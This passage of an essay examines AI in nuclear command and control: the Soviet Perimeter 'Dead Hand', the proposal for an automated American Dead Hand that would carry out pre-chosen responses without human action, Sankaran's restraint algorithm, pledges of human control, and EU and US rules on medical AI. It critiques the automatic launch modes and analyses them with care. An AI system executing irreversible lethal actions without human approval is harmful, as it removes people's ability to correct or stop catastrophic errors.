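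So Weizenbaum and Moor reach the same answer about launching, for different reasons. Moor was already concerned in 1979 that computers took part in decisions about missiles, and that even their immediate users might trust them too readily. At a conference that year, Weizenbaum proposed a minimal rule, which Fuchs-Kittowski quotes: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." This may be his most useful contribution to the nuclear case, because if no person ought to start a war on a few minutes' evidence, it doesn't matter whether a computer would do it more competently.

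### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Some advocates of automation begin with the case where nobody with authority is left alive to decide. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often known as Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even then. Its command missiles would transmit launch orders to the silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command.

According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), Soviet forces were physically incapable of carrying out a launch order in peacetime. A suspected attack might prompt a preliminary order that would remove this obstacle. That order would also authorise a reserve command post to order retaliation, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff were gone.

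Sources disagree about whether a person at the reserve post would then make a decision. In a 1992 interview, General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described a fully automatic system. He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it and that nobody would need to push a button. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises the interview from notes. Blair (1993) called the system a "doomsday machine" after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it. An article in War on the Rocks describes a less automatic system, which would pass launch authority to a lower-level official if it could not reach the leadership.

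Podvig reports that Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss putting the system in an automatic mode during periods of threat and warning the adversary that the mode was on. The idea did not have enough support among the leaders, and the documents show that the system never operated that way. Podvig adds that outsiders do not know how much freedom the operators would have had.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Korobushin also said that the system was off and that the leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, described Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command missiles, according to Rijmenants (2010). Engineers could therefore have built an automatic trigger that the leaders never switched on. This is only a guess, but it fits both the general's memory and the documents. Russian Defense Policy quotes the retired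 general Viktor Yesin as saying that Perimeter still exists and works, and that Russia has improved it.

The best argument for such a system is that it could give leaders more time to judge whether a warning is real. A leader who is confident of retaliation even after his own death has less reason to launch on a warning that may be false. He can wait for the first explosion, and if there isn't one, he has avoided a catastrophe.

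The danger is that leaders would switch the system on only in a crisis, when an accident is most likely to look like an attack. Korobushin's interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger it. He replied that the system was not on, which is reassuring in ordinary times but leaves open whether an earthquake could trigger it during a crisis.

### An American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an AI-based system to direct the United States' response to an attack. They argue in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* that new weapons leave a president too little time to decide, and they quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. A president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct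 the forces. This would go further than Perimeter, because the system would respond to its own assessment of missiles still in flight.

They discuss three alternatives. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, attack first on strong intelligence, or place missiles close enough to adversaries to give them equally short warning. They admit that AI is "no panacea", and that a program that learned Go by playing repeatedly could not learn nuclear war that way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted eerie similarities between their proposal and the Soviet system. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that most of the response had been critical and wrote that they had chosen a provocative title to attract readers.

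Five years later they described the idea in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During a real attack, the system in manual mode would show the president the response chosen for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis, it would carry out that response. Several different algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

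Their criticism of the present arrangement is serious. They say presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would face the decision for the first time with missiles on the way. Someone who has thought about the decision calmly for a week may well judge better than someone who has less than ten minutes, and the manual mode could help with that.

The automatic mode raises the specification problem again. No real attack will exactly match a scenario from a meeting two years earlier, so the system has to determine which scenario is closest. Suppose the president has chosen one response to an attack on missile silos and another to an attack on cities, and warheads appear to be heading for a silo field next to a city. A rule will have to determine which scenario applies, and the president may never have thought about how to choose between them. Agreement between algorithms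 would not help much if they all used the same scenarios or the same faulty data. If the algorithms disagreed, people would have to decide in the few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin consider too short.

### A program that argues for restraint

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes using AI to slow people down. He thinks warning systems already process data quickly enough, and that further advances may add little. In his view, decision-makers lack help with the fear of starting a war by mistake. The algorithm would look for evidence that an apparent attack is not happening, and present it when everything else suggests that the attack is real. Developers would train it on earlier false alarms.

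This is closer to what Petrov did than anything in the Dead Hand proposals, and it leaves the decision with people. But famous false alarms are few and had quite different causes, so a program trained on the ones caused by the moon and the faulty chip might not recognise a false alarm with a new cause. Thousands of routine alerts could supply more examples, but none of them would be examples of a real nuclear attack.

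A program built to argue for restraint could also make an attack seem more likely. Suppose it finds an innocent explanation for 95 per cent of false alarms, and wrongly finds one for 10 per cent of real attacks. Finding an explanation divides the odds of an attack by about nine, but finding none multiplies them by 18 (0.90 divided by 0.05), for example from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 556. Officers who had come to rely on the program might take its failure to find an explanation as confirmation of an attack. If it always argued that the alarm was false, its arguments would carry no information, and the officers would soon learn to ignore it.

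### Promises of human control over nuclear weapons

In the United States, the president alone can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Lowther and McGiffin quote the Congressional Research Service's explanation that the president may consult advisers but needs nobody's agreement, and that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. Keeping the decision with people can mean keeping it with one person, which provides no protection if that person misjudges.

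Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment that year in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty has no rule about computers or about who must authorise a launch. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

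The Lima statement covers the decision but not the warning or advice that leads to it. A president could receive one AI system's report of an attack, see the response that another recommends and approve it within two minutes, and both governments could truthfully say that a human had been in control. The 2022 American commitment is broader because it also covers informing the president, which includes warning him. But an officer who only passes on a program's assessment is also a human in the loop, and the commitment sets no standard for what she must know or how much time she must have to check the assessment.

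In December 2024, Congress stated as policy in its annual defence act that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This would be an obstacle to Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, even if they argued that the president had already decided when he chose his responses and switched the system on. The policy would not prevent the manual mode, or an AI system that assessed warnings.

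Russia joined neither the 2022 joint paper nor the Lima statement. Podvig notes that Russia's 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use in response to "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and that a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. The doctrine permits launch on warning but doesn't require it, and he thinks Russia may have included this option partly to make an attacker less certain. How officers, or a program, would establish that the data are reliable is a separate question.

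In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, calling for human control and oversight. More than a hundred countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and such resolutions are not legally binding. China and the United States have continued to talk directly. Axios reported in September 2026 that after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries could use these talks to discuss AI in warning systems, but the talks alone do not limit what either country may build.

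### The rules for medical software

Medical rules are more detailed and deal directly with advice. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

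These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 will not generally require a doctor to approve each result. It gives her the means to disagree with the program, which helps patients only if she disagrees at the right moments. A hospital could give a well-trained doctor an override button and so many cases that she hardly ever had time to use it. The article is also close to the rule about overrides that Moor rejected. That rule seems sensible for most current medical programs, but legislators may have to reconsider it if a program becomes so good that doctors usually do harm by overruling it.

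Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption and relaxed its treatment of programs that offer only a single recommendation.

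The exemption suits a program like MYCIN, whose rules a doctor could read. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the reasons the model displays may not be the basis for its answer. Whether software counts as a device also depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do, so the device rules may not cover a general chatbot that nobody markets for medical use, even if a doctor consults it about a specific patient.
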